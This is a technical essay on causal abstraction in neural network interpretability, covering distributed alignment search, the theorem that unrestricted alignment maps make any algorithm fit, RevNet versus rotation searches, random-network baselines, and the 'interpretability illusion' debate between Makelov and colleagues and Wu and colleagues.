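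The relabelling makes interventions more complicated. To set l to +1 and leave r alone, the experimenter has to do more than overwrite d₁, because the output doesn't depend on d₁. The rule for d₂ also has to be replaced with one that depends only on the right pair. These operations are still as orderly as the account demands, since setting l to u and r to v, in either order, leaves d₁ = u and d₂ = uv. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that no set of points can serve as the representation here, and say that we have to think of an operation on the circuit instead.

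No rotation can perform this relabelling, because the relabelling multiplies two coordinates and a rotation only takes weighted sums of them. Plotted as points (d₁, d₂), the four rows of the table form the corners of a square, and r has the same value at opposite corners. A point's position along any line through the origin is a weighted sum of d₁ and d₂, so the positions of opposite corners average to zero. This is true of both the r = +1 pair and the r = −1 pair, so no threshold on any such line can separate the two pairs.

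A swap fails in the same way. Take a base in which both pairs match, (1, 1), and a source in which neither does, (−1, 1). Replacing l alone should give −1, because the left pair would then differ while the right pair still matched. Suppose the sign of d₂ decides the answer, and the experimenter swaps along a line at an angle θ to the d₁ axis. The formula for swapping a single direction gives

d₂ = 1 − sin 2θ

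which is never below zero. Swapping the entire activation does not help either, since the source's own answer is +1. A researcher who used DAS on these two values would conclude that the shortcut circuit does not implement the pairwise algorithm. A researcher who allowed any translation would conclude that it does. They would be applying the same definition to the same circuit, and would disagree only about C.

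### Which translations to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard do not settle on one class of maps. They see some appeal in linear maps, which include rotations, because a later part of a system can easily read out information in linear form. They also knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear codes in small networks. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they map brain activity onto computational models. Some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others suspect they are too restrictive.

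Philosophers have proposed other limits. Peter Godfrey-Smith has discussed using a notion of naturalness to rule out contrived mappings, and others want an independent theory of what an internal state represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that such limits need a justification beyond control, because any translation gives an experimenter perfect control in principle. They maintain this even though Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on C, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task.

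They respond by separating implementation from explanation. The shortcut circuit may implement the pairwise algorithm, but that algorithm would explain the circuit poorly. Researchers usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of answers, and for this the units have to be "native to how the system works." Shea is stricter, and thinks talk of representation is justified only if the representation is central to how the system generalises.

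Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a child who has learned the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child really uses the pairwise algorithm, it should also handle arrows that point up or down, once it can feed them into the same comparison. This is a reasonable test of whether the child has a general concept of sameness, but it does not separate the two circuits, because they give the same answer for every input and a child who can feed the arrows into one can also feed them into the other.

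A better test would be to train each circuit further, for example to output only whether the right pair matches. The pairwise circuit already has r and needs one new connection. The shortcut circuit has to multiply d₁ by d₂ or start again from the inputs, because no weighted sum of d₁ and d₂ gives the answer. This difference in how easily the two networks learn something new doesn't depend on which axes a researcher prefers. It also gives a reason to favour rotations over arbitrary translations, at least where later layers begin by taking weighted sums.

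### Usable or primitive?

Even with C restricted to rotations, a separate causal role shows that a network can use a concept, but not that the concept is primitive. For example, BERT has a subspace for entailment that splits into two words.

This subspace even seems to meet the three conditions for representing entailment. It carries the information, because the two words determine whether one entails the other. Later layers use it, and a swap can make it misrepresent the relation. Yet Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, denied that it encodes the relation, so they require more than a clean swap.

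A defender of the permissive view can reasonably reply that "basic" only makes sense relative to a causal model. The whole subspace is a unit in a model with a variable for entailment, and its two parts are units in a finer model with a variable for each word. Both models can be correct, just as d₁ and d₂ correctly describe the shortcut circuit even if r does too. Anyone who wants the smallest units can apply DAS again inside each subspace, as Geiger and colleagues did, and the permissive view can count the resulting parts as more basic than the whole.

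This reply answers the objection, but it means that a clean swap alone cannot show that a unit is primitive. That requires further evidence. The reply also depends on smaller units being easy to rank, as words are when they make up an entailment relation. Sometimes two candidates are equally good and neither is part of the other.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, discuss such a case. It is a tiny network that copies its input x, and along one choice of axes its output is the sum

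x − x + x

In the sum x − x + x, replacing either the first or the last term with the value x′ from a source input changes the result to x′. So two perpendicular directions, one a neuron and the other appearing only after a rotation, both behave exactly like a variable for the input.

Wu and his co-authors accept both descriptions, and connect the existence of several correct accounts with "the lack of preferred bases in linear algebra." They also acknowledge that causal abstraction can show only that a known set of interventions fails to distinguish a network from an algorithm, not that the two have the same structure. They think several correct accounts are likely whenever the network is complex and the algorithm simple, as is usual in interpretability research. On the permissive view, the neuron and the rotated direction are equally good units for x, and no further fact makes one of them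 the real unit.

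## Can a flexible enough search find any concept in any network?

If every network had every description, finding one would be uninformative, though it does little harm if the network that computes x − x + x has two correct descriptions. Putnam and Searle raised this worry about physical systems in general. For example, we can label the state of a rock warming in the sun "green" at eight o'clock, "yellow" at nine and "red" at ten. Under these labels, the rock runs a program that takes a traffic light from green to yellow to red. We could also choose labels under which it runs any other three-step program.

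The labels describe only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if a pedestrian had pressed a button. Each label also applies to a whole state, whereas most programs have several variables that affect one another. Chalmers requires separate parts with the right causal relations, which seems to exclude the rock. Interchange interventions, which change one variable at a time, seem to meet this requirement. But Sutter and colleagues proved that the triviality problem returns if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Geiger, Harding and Icard call this an even stronger triviality argument than the classic ones.

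### A map that makes every swap succeed

The theorem applies to any network and algorithm that meet five conditions:

1. One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some activation at that layer makes the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
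5. The network solves the task.

If these conditions hold, there is an alignment map under which every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. This includes swaps of several variables and swaps in several layers at once, provided the new values come from real inputs or from earlier swaps.

The conditions are fairly mild. A ReLU could violate the second by destroying information, but Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights maps different texts to different activations with probability 1. They also found that no two of 1,280,000 inputs to the equality network produced identical activations.

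The proof constructs the map. In a simplified version, there is one layer with two new coordinates, one for the variable we want to swap and one spare. Let aₙ be the activation that input n produces, and define the map φ on these activations by

φ(aₙ) = (n, n)

Either coordinate alone now identifies the whole input. Suppose the objects in the equality task come from a finite list, the base BBCD is input 17 and the source ABCC is input 42. Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17). No input produces this point by itself, so we are still free to decide which activation φ⁻¹ turns it into. The left pair of input 42 does not match, and neither does the right pair of input 17, so the causal model's answer is "true". We therefore choose an activation that makes the remaining layers output "true". For any base b and source s, the rule is

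φ⁻¹(s, b) = an unused activation that produces the algorithm's answer after the swap

There are always more unused activations. Networks are continuous, so if one activation clearly produces "true", so do all the activations in a small region around it, and that region contains more points than there are pairs of numbered inputs. This treats activations as exact real numbers, which is an idealisation because a computer can store only finitely many. To match the network with a different algorithm, we keep the same coordinates and look up different answers.

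The map's success tells us almost nothing about the network, which only has to supply some activations for each answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper on causal abstraction, points out that exact agreement under interventions does not show where a network represents each variable. In this construction, both coordinates identify the entire input, so neither represents the left equality in particular. We could equally have swapped the second coordinate and kept the first as the spare.

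The fifth condition matters only when no swap changes the activation, because the network then has to give the right answer unaided. An experiment that scores only swaps that change the activation could therefore succeed on a network that cannot do the task.

### Trained and untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but gradient descent may not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the search with three kinds of map: none at all, which leaves the neurons as they are, a rotation, and a reversible network, or RevNet. A RevNet is an invertible neural network. One of its layers divides an activation into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

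y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ recovers x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ then recovers x₁, so the map is invertible whatever F and G compute. Adding layers or widening F and G makes it more flexible.

With RevNets, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers of the equality network, whereas with rotations it had dropped in the third. The claim that the network has merged the equalities by layer 3 therefore depends on whether the map is a rotation or a RevNet. More worryingly, the most flexible RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

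The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models ever learned the task, but the search, using a RevNet, matched the algorithm to all four. The match was perfect when the models' weights were still random, and somewhat worse for the 31M and 70M models after full training.

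The search was also repeated at different stages of the 410M model's training. The model starts to master the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Rotations approached perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

These flexible searches did not always succeed. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410M model and found no alignment for one version that had learned the task. They attribute this failure to poor training of the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard find such difficulties reassuring, and stress that even multi-layered RevNets could not learn the required maps. Their claim is true of the account in which the equality network stores the identity of the first object, but it does not fit the other results.

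For the identity of the first object, the RevNet scored over 0.99 on its training swaps when given only 1,000 of them, but never exceeded 0.55 when given 1,280,000. The trained network may make this variable especially hard to isolate. In its first layer, the nearest activations that agree on both equalities are about 20 times closer together than the nearest ones that disagree on at least one. Among the raw inputs, they are only about twice as close. Training has pushed inputs with the same equalities together, which suggests that equality matters to the network's computation in a way that the first object's identity does not.

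### When the right algorithm is known

In most experiments nobody knows which algorithm the network really uses, so a high IIA for a rival account could be a discovery. Sutter and colleagues removed this doubt by training networks to use a particular algorithm. The task involves three pairs of objects. If P, Q and R stand for a match in the first, second and third pair, the answer is

(P and Q) or (Q and R) = Q and (P or R)

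The two sides always agree, but they suggest different intermediate variables. An algorithm based on the left side computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", while one based on the right side computes Q and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network for each algorithm, adjusting its weights until swaps of chosen groups of neurons in the second layer had the right effects. They then froze the weights and searched that layer for both algorithms. The approximate IIAs were:

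| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm sought | Neurons or rotation | RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | 0.75 | Nearly 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | Q and (P or R) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both networks, while RevNets barely distinguished the two. This is good evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem, but weaker evidence for rotations, because the training placed the variables on groups of neurons, where a rotation can easily find them. A network that stored the same variables along curves would be a harder test.

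### Allowing only rotations

The obvious remedy is to forbid flexible maps. The proof uses a map whose destination is chosen separately for every pair of base and source. A rotation doesn't allow this, because it has a fixed number of angles and applies the same weighted sums to every activation, so the theorem does not extend to rotations.

Whether restricting the search to rotations is principled depends on the reason for it. If researchers allow only rotations because they believe that networks encode concepts linearly, they cannot cite the success of rotations as independent evidence for that belief, and they will miss any concept that lies on a curve. Sutter and colleagues accept the restriction for features that researchers already have reason to think are linear. A better reason for the restriction is that later layers can easily read linear information. But a network could also use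 nonlinear concepts, because several layers together can read a curved encoding.

Rotations can also find structure in networks that have learned nothing. In their original work on DAS, Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which got half of the equality questions right by chance. They kept the input at 16 numbers and varied the width of the hidden layers. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the input. Geiger and colleagues had expected this because each additional neuron computes another random function of the input, which makes it more likely that some weighted sum of these functions will happen to act like equality.

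The experiment is presented as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. The results from the small networks support this claim, but those from the wide networks show that it has limits. It's also unclear how wide is too wide for a language model, whose input is text of varying length rather than 16 numbers.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that in trained networks, even linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, a more flexible class of linear maps ("rotation+linear") made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. English verbs do not agree with gender, so a high IIA there is misleading. Plain rotations were less prone to such errors, but they failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed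 more flexibility. Excluding curved maps therefore makes false discoveries rarer but does not prevent them, and it also means missing some real variables.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard can accept the theorem because they separate implementation from explanation. They compare it to results in control theory showing that any system that regulates its surroundings well must contain a model of them. On this reading, the proof gives a method for controlling the network in terms of any suitable algorithm, even if nobody can carry it out in practice.

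The recipe requires the experimenter to work out the algorithm's answer for every swap before building the map, so the experimenter learns nothing new about the network from the resulting control. By Geiger, Harding and Icard's own standard, which is prediction in new circumstances, such an account explains little. The map can therefore be tested on unfamiliar inputs, without assuming anything about the shape of the encoding. A map that merely lists the right answers for known inputs should fail this test.

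An ordinary split between training and test data is not strict enough. Sutter and colleagues measured all their main results on swaps that the search had not seen, but in the name task, the new test sentences reused names from training. When they used separate sets of names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer found an alignment in the untrained 410M model, so its earlier success there must have relied on familiar names. In the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the rotation scored reasonably well.

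The equality task shows that new inputs do not always expose a spurious match. Its objects are random lists of numbers, so practically every object in the test data was new, yet the RevNet still scored over 80% on untrained networks. A random layer probably preserves enough information about the objects for the RevNet to compare them itself. A map that learns a general rule for the task in this way will generalise well, even though the network has not learned that rule.

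Researchers also have to decide which inputs count as new. New sentences with old names were too easy a test, and someone has to notice such a weakness before designing a harder one. Testing generalisation is still the best motivated of the remedies, because it follows from what explanations are for, but passing a test rules out only the kind of memorisation it targets.

### Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

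If an untrained network can produce a high IIA, researchers can measure that score and subtract it from the trained network's. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this on statistical grounds. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of spots tested found some in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result for BERT with random weights, whose activations predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive.

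It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against the hypothesis that the network computes nothing relevant. For DAS, one would run the same search on, say, 20 randomised copies of the network. The probability that the trained network would have a higher IIA than all of them by chance is 1/21, or just under 5%. Researchers could also randomise only one block of layers, or use a checkpoint from early in training.

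Such comparisons with randomised networks work with any kind of map. The RevNet results for the Pythia models would fail this test, since random weights already gave a perfect score, which no trained model can beat. The comparisons would also protect against accidental structure in very wide layers, provided the randomised networks are equally wide. The baseline that Wu and colleagues used for Alpaca does not offer this protection, because it tests random rotations on a trained network, and the worry is that a learned rotation could succeed on an untrained one.

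In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a related idea called control tasks for probes, small models that learn to predict a concept from activations. The researcher also trains the probe on arbitrary labels assigned to words. If it predicts these as accurately as the real concept, its success shows only that it can memorise. For DAS, one could assign arbitrary answers to the swaps in the same way. The theorem's unrestricted map would score perfectly on both the real and the arbitrary answers. But similar scores on the two do not show that a concept is absent, because a concept with a complicated encoding may require a map flexible enough to memorise too.

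Even a clear win over random networks does not identify the algorithm. On the task with three pairs, RevNets often exceeded 0.80 in untrained networks, and came close to 1.00 for both algorithms in networks built to use only one of them. Both accounts would therefore beat the baseline, although one is wrong. *The Dead Salmons* has a name for this problem, non-identifiability, and a formula that makes it precise. The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the questions researchers want it to answer:

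L(e) = average of D(q, Sₑ(q)) over all questions q

Here D measures how far the explanation's answer Sₑ(q) is from what the network does. If the questions are swaps and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1, then L(e) = 1 − IIA. An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest possible risk, ignoring differences that researchers regard as harmless. The theorem implies that every suitable algorithm has a risk of zero when the maps are unrestricted.

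The paper's main remedy for causal methods is to ask richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions. This can help when the class of maps is limited, but if the map is unrestricted, further swaps between inputs cannot help because the theorem already covers every combination of them.

### Preferring simpler maps

The remaining option is to allow flexible maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Some proposed plotting one against the other, and others measuring the length of the shortest description of the labels.

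A penalty needs a measure of complexity, and counting parameters, an obvious choice, can rank a curved map as simpler than a rotation. The activations of the 410M Pythia model have 1,024 coordinates, so a rotation has over 520,000 independent angles. A RevNet layer, which is a curved map, has only about 130,000 weights if F and G each have a single hidden layer of 64 neurons. Considering the rotation simpler requires another criterion, such as whether the map preserves straight lines, and that brings back the assumption about how networks encode concepts.

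Looking for the simplest explanation may also leave more than one candidate. *The Dead Salmons* notes that researchers have found many incompatible circuits that are each faithful to a network and as small as possible.

Tracking how the required complexity of the map changes during training may be more useful than setting a limit on it. In the 410M model, RevNets with one or two layers eventually matched the eight-layer RevNet by reaching perfect IIA, and rotations came close. The model's activations evidently changed so that a simpler map was enough. Sutter and colleagues admit that this tempts them to favour the linear hypothesis, but they could not turn the intuition into a formal argument. They also note that rotations sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation may itself learn part of the task.

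## Can a swap succeed along a direction the network does not normally use?

A rotation cannot store a separate answer for every pair of inputs, but it can combine two directions that play unrelated roles in the network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that a swap along such a combination can produce the intended change in the answer, even if the network's ordinary computation does not use that combination. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is the tiny network that copies its input and whose output, along one choice of axes, is x − x + x.

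### A network with three neurons

The network turns its input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and then computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron holds the input, but its output weight is 0, so changing it cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction *disconnected*. The second neuron has the largest output weight but is 0 for every input. They call a direction *dormant* if swaps between real inputs have practically no effect along it, although other values would change the output. The third neuron receives the input and passes it on.

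Swapping the third neuron therefore works as expected. If the base input is x and the source input is x′, the activation becomes (x, 0, x′) and the output x′. Now consider a swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. The formula for swapping a single direction gives

h* = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x, which is again x′. For x = 1 and x′ = 5, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output from 1 to 5.

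This swap works because the first neuron differs between the two inputs and the second can influence the output. Swapping either neuron alone does not change the output. The combined swap sets the second neuron to 2, a value it never has for any input, while the third neuron, which normally carries the input to the output, stays at its old value of 1.

### The same network after a rotation

In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues rewrite the hidden layer in new perpendicular axes:

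| New axis | Activation along it | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 | Passes the input on |
| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 | Disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

The supposedly illusory direction is now the one that passes the input on. The direction of the old third neuron has the new coordinates (0, −0.82, 0.58), so it mixes a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Someone who had received the network in this form would have called the old third neuron's direction the illusion. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say the distinction is artificial in their example.

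Some properties of a direction do not depend on the axes. One is how much of it is disconnected. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so we can measure what share of a direction's squared length is perpendicular to that. Another is how far a swap moves the activation from the line through (1, 0, 1), on which all natural activations lie. The table gives both for four directions, with distances as multiples of the difference between the two inputs:

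| Direction swapped | Output | Disconnected share | Distance from natural activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | x′ | 80% | 0.71 |
| "Illusory" direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | x′ | 60% | 0.61 |
| Direction in which activations vary, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | x′ | 90% | 0 |
| Direction the output responds to, (0, 2, 1)/√5 | x′ | 0% | 0.42 |

All four swaps copy the source input perfectly. The third neuron does worse than the illusory direction on both measures, and nothing in this network's geometry gives a reason to prefer the neuron.

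A boundary between components would favour it. Suppose the first two neurons belong to one component of the network and the third to another. Swapping the entire first component does not change the output, because its first neuron is disconnected and its second is 0 for both inputs. Yet swapping along one direction inside this component changes the output completely. The rotation no longer helps, because it mixes the third neuron with the other two across the boundary.

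Makelov and colleagues rely on such boundaries in real networks. They argue that the components of a transformer do different jobs. MLP layers tend to recall facts, while attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, tend to handle tasks that rearrange what is in the prompt. Axes that mix the two would give a more complicated explanation. This argument assumes less than treating every neuron as special, because it doesn't rule out any rotation within a component.

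### The name task in GPT-2

They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using a name task like the one for the Pythia models. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and then names John again as the one giving away some milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use it to pick the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task.

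Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal among the MLP layer's hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after that layer. Their base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names at the start, so a successful swap makes the model choose the wrong name. They tested the directions on a sentence template, names, objects and places that had not occurred in training.

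They measured how far each swap shifts the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A logit is the score a model gives a word before converting its scores into probabilities. Without a swap, the right name's logit is about 3.5 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of 33 to 1. A shift of 100% makes the two names equally likely, a larger shift favours the wrong name, and a negative shift makes the right name even more likely.

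| Part swapped | Shift in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space cannot affect the output. The learned direction lies partly in these disconnected dimensions. Removing that part cuts the shift from 46.7% to 13.5%, though it should make no difference if the rest of the direction was responsible for the shift. Makelov and colleagues also found that the disconnected part distinguishes the two name orders much better than the rest does, as in the three-neuron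 network.

The residual direction loses little in the same test. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later layers, so the test counts as connected only the 192 dimensions that determine where the three main name-picking heads attend. The learned direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. In addition, no signal can bypass a swap in the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers contribute at this position passes through it, whereas the name signal can bypass the MLP layer.

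In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on an MLP layer with random weights and added the effect of the swap to the output of the real layer. The resulting direction shifted the logit difference even more than the original direction did. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so such a direction can exist just because the layer receives the signal and can write to the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find one in almost every MLP layer between two components that exchange a signal.

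### What the reply establishes

In their reply, Wu and colleagues apply the same test to the third neuron of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Removing the neuron's disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector changes the output by only 20% of the difference between the inputs, so by this standard the neuron loses 80% of its effect.

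The 80% loss depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, the last direction in the table of four, and a swap along it has the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that this rescaling would make the loss even larger, but it removes the loss. A modified form of their conclusion still holds, because the test cannot single out the neuron with either set of vectors. At length 1, the illusory direction loses nothing either, and with the shortened vectors it loses 60%, less than the neuron.

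This does little to undermine the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues note that the code used for that experiment does rescale the vectors, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% cannot be due to shortened vectors.

Their second objection is that an MLP direction that flips only 4.2% of answers is a failed search, not an illusion. When they repeated the experiment, they obtained an IIA of 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. A shift in the logit difference can indeed be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference shrinks by about 50%, although the answer stays the same. But GPT-2 is usually much more confident. At a typical logit difference of 3.5, a shift of 46.7% reduces the odds in favor of the right name from 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a lot for a layer that is supposed to be uninvolved. Makelov and colleagues add that several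 heads jointly produce the signal, so one should not expect a single component to flip many answers. With 100 dimensions instead of one, the share of flipped answers rose to 13%.

Makelov and colleagues also report a stronger effect on factual recall. In the larger model GPT2-XL, a swap along one MLP direction can, for example, make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The criticism is more convincing here because they trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so its success supports only the uninteresting causal model "return the source's answer".

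Wu and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a network's activations to avoid disconnected directions, so a useful representation will often lie partly in them. They would regard a well-supported case of the effect as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", which fits their view that a network can have several correct descriptions.

The reply shows that having a disconnected part does not count against a direction, and that the three-neuron network cannot show which of its directions is real. But we still cannot infer from a successful swap that the network uses the swapped part. The two sides agree about the MLP layer itself, since Wu and colleagues conclude from its low IIA that it carries hardly any information about the order of the names. A low IIA is a sensible warning, but the experiment with random weights shows that the size of an effect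 can depend little on what a layer has learned. Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the MLP direction is not part of how the model normally does the task, provided one accepts the MLP layer as a meaningful part of the model.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid the question of what is disconnected by comparing every learned swap with whole-state patching at the same place. Whole-state patching involves no learning, so its effect comes from the network alone. Learned parts of an activation often have more effect than the whole activation, though one would expect them to have less. In GPT-2's MLP layer, for instance, swapping the learned direction shifts the logit difference by 46.7%, while swapping the whole activation shifts it by −8%.

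The explanation requires only a little algebra. Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w list how strongly the output score responds to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning that we treat the response as a straight line, swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes the score by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The second factor measures how far the swap moves the activation, and the first how much the score changes per unit of movement. If d₁ to dₙ are a full set of perpendicular directions, their effects add up to that of whole-state patching:

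e(d₁) + e(d₂) + … + e(dₙ) = w·Δ

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the score the other way.

The three-neuron network is linear, so these formulas are exact. Here w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (1, 0, 1) times the difference between the inputs:

| Direction | w·d | d·Δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | +1 |
| (−1, 1, 0)/√2 | 1.41 | −0.71 | −1 |
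| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The sum is +1, the same as the effect of patching the whole state. The illusory direction also has an effect of +1, which does not exceed that of the whole, so the comparison does not detect it. Tanyel and Ayvaz point this out themselves and note that the illusion is defined by its mechanism rather than its size. But if the first two neurons form their own component, patching that whole component has an effect of +1 − 1 = 0, which the illusory direction exceeds. The comparison therefore depends on the same component boundary as the argument of Makelov and colleagues.

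Other directions in this network do exceed the whole. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, the largest possible effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

when θ is below 90 degrees. The direction with this effect lies halfway between Δ and w. In the three-neuron network θ is about 72 degrees, so a swap along the best direction changes the output by 2.08 times the difference between the inputs. The ordinary DAS objective, which raises the probability of the predicted answer, keeps rewarding a larger effect until that probability is close to 1, and so tends to select directions of this kind.

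### How large the excess is

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the readout, the last activation before the output, where whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. The effect of DAS exceeded this total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Its median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between w and the average change in activation was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula allows an effect of up to about 3.3 times the total.

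In subject–verb agreement, the excess over the total effect does not come from changing the noun itself. A defender of DAS could argue that the whole activation contains other information that works against the concept, and that DAS removes it. Many of the sentence pairs, for example, change both the noun and its number, as from "senators" to "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore built pairs that change only the number, and the medians hardly moved, from 1.17 to 2.09 times the total effect before to 1.20 to 2.14 times after.

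In the six smallest models, they also compared the two kinds of swap at 18,221 places, each a region of the sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with a second region. The median of these DAS effects was only 4% of the total effect, but about one in ten exceeded 43%.

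Much of the excess effect passes through attention. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole state produces 10% of the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produces 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base input, the effect of DAS fell to 9%. Patching the learned direction had made later heads attend to this word more strongly than the real source activation does. Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess.

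IIA can fail to show that a direction has a larger effect than whole-state patching, because it only counts whether the answer changes. If whole-state patching gets every pair right, a direction with three times its effect cannot have a higher IIA. When whole-state patching makes mistakes, the larger effect can raise IIA. This may help explain why rotations in Sutter and colleagues' experiments sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy.

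A direction can be valid even if swapping along it has a larger effect than swapping the whole state. Swapping along the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, and flips more answers. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network produces by itself, not whether the direction represents the concept.

The comparison also does not apply to every use of DAS. Tanyel and Ayvaz chose tasks in which the desired answer is the source input's own answer. In the equality task, by contrast, swapping either equality of ABCC into BBCD should change the answer from "false" to "true", but swapping both should leave it "false", because the network has to combine the two values non-linearly. The first-order sum does not hold here, and a correct account predicts that a part will have more effect than the whole.

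### Activations outside the normal range

In the three-neuron network, swapping the third neuron produces activations that no input produces, just as the swap along the illusory direction does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from a point on its right edge and the second from a point on its top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Swaps always stay inside a region only if it is a box whose sides line up with the swapped axes. The paper also measured the effect in language models, including for Boundless DAS in the price task, and found that swapped activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differed from each other.

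The paper regards such divergence as harmless for many purposes if it does not affect later computation, for example because it lies in disconnected directions. It is more serious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. The paper constructs a network with three ReLU neurons that outputs "A" when their sum is above zero. The neurons' values are (0.25, 0, 0) or (0, 0.5, 0) on natural A inputs and all 0 on B inputs. A common intervention adds the difference between the average A and average B activations to a B activation. For one of the two B inputs, this gives (0, 0, 0.5). The output changes to "A" as intended, but through a neuron that no natural input activates.

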